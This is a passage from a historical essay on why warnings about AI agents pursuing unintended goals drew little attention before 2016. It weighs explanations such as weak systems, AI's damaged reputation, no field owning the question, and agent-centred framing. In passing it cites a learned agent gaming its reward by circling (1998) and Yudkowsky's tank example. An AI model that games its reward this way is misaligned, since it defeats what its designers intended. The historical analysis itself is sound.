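Fifteen years separate Hibbard's column from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. For about twelve of them, until Mnih and colleagues' Atari system in 2013, learned agents were mostly too weak to worry anyone who wasn't looking far ahead. Their weakness can account for most of the delay. It explains why interest rose when it did, why Ng knew about agents and still wasn't concerned, and why Karnofsky changed his mind about tools when he saw how well reinforcement learning was working. It doesn't explain why so few people prepared, since the circling cyclist had shown the problem on a small scale in 1998 and Wiener had recognized it without a working system.

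The damaged reputation of AI explains some of the silence. Researchers who had stopped calling their work AI to keep their funding had little reason to speculate about machines taking over the world, and Karnofsky's contacts were still afraid of appearing unserious after 2013. This fear probably mattered most between 2013 and 2016, when the systems were already improving. But it is a better explanation for why researchers said nothing than for why Bostrom's points were new to so many of them.

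Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, concluded instead that the question was neglected because no academic field was responsible for it. The risks involved both technical and social matters and didn't bear on any problem researchers could already observe. On this account, nobody had examined the warnings and found them wrong, because it was nobody's job to examine them. This explanation could apply to the whole period, but it partly restates what needs explaining, which is why no field took up the question. Reinforcement learning would have been an obvious field to study it, but its researchers didn't take it up either.

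The people who gave the warnings also framed them in ways that made them hard to use. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky wrote about designing "goal architectures", as though engineers would write down a machine's goals instead of training a network and finding out afterwards what it pursued. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) complained that studies of very intelligent machines typically assumed a rational agent with a utility function, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. A researcher who fitted networks to data could reasonably reply that none of the systems in the laboratory looked like that. This framing may have delayed recognition by several years, since the field responded once Amodei and colleagues had restated the problem. But mainstream researchers also took little notice of Yudkowsky's argument about the tanks, which was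 about trained networks, so better examples might not have been enough before 2013.

The statistical picture therefore explains little of the delay directly. Karnofsky is the only clear case before 2013 of someone who rejected the warnings on the grounds that a program that calculates doesn't want anything. He wasn't a machine learning researcher, and he later stopped believing that experts rejected the warnings for this reason.

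The statistical picture may have had more influence through textbooks that left out reinforcement learning, because students who relied on them had no occasion to see an agent pursue the wrong goal. This influence is plausible, and it could have worked without anyone arguing that functions have no goals. But its effect is hard to separate from that of free data sets and paying customers, which Langley blamed for the same narrow choice of tasks. Referees' reports and grant reviews from 2000 to 2012 might help separate these causes. If reviewers often rejected work on machine goals as confused, the statistical picture deserves more of the blame than the public record supports.
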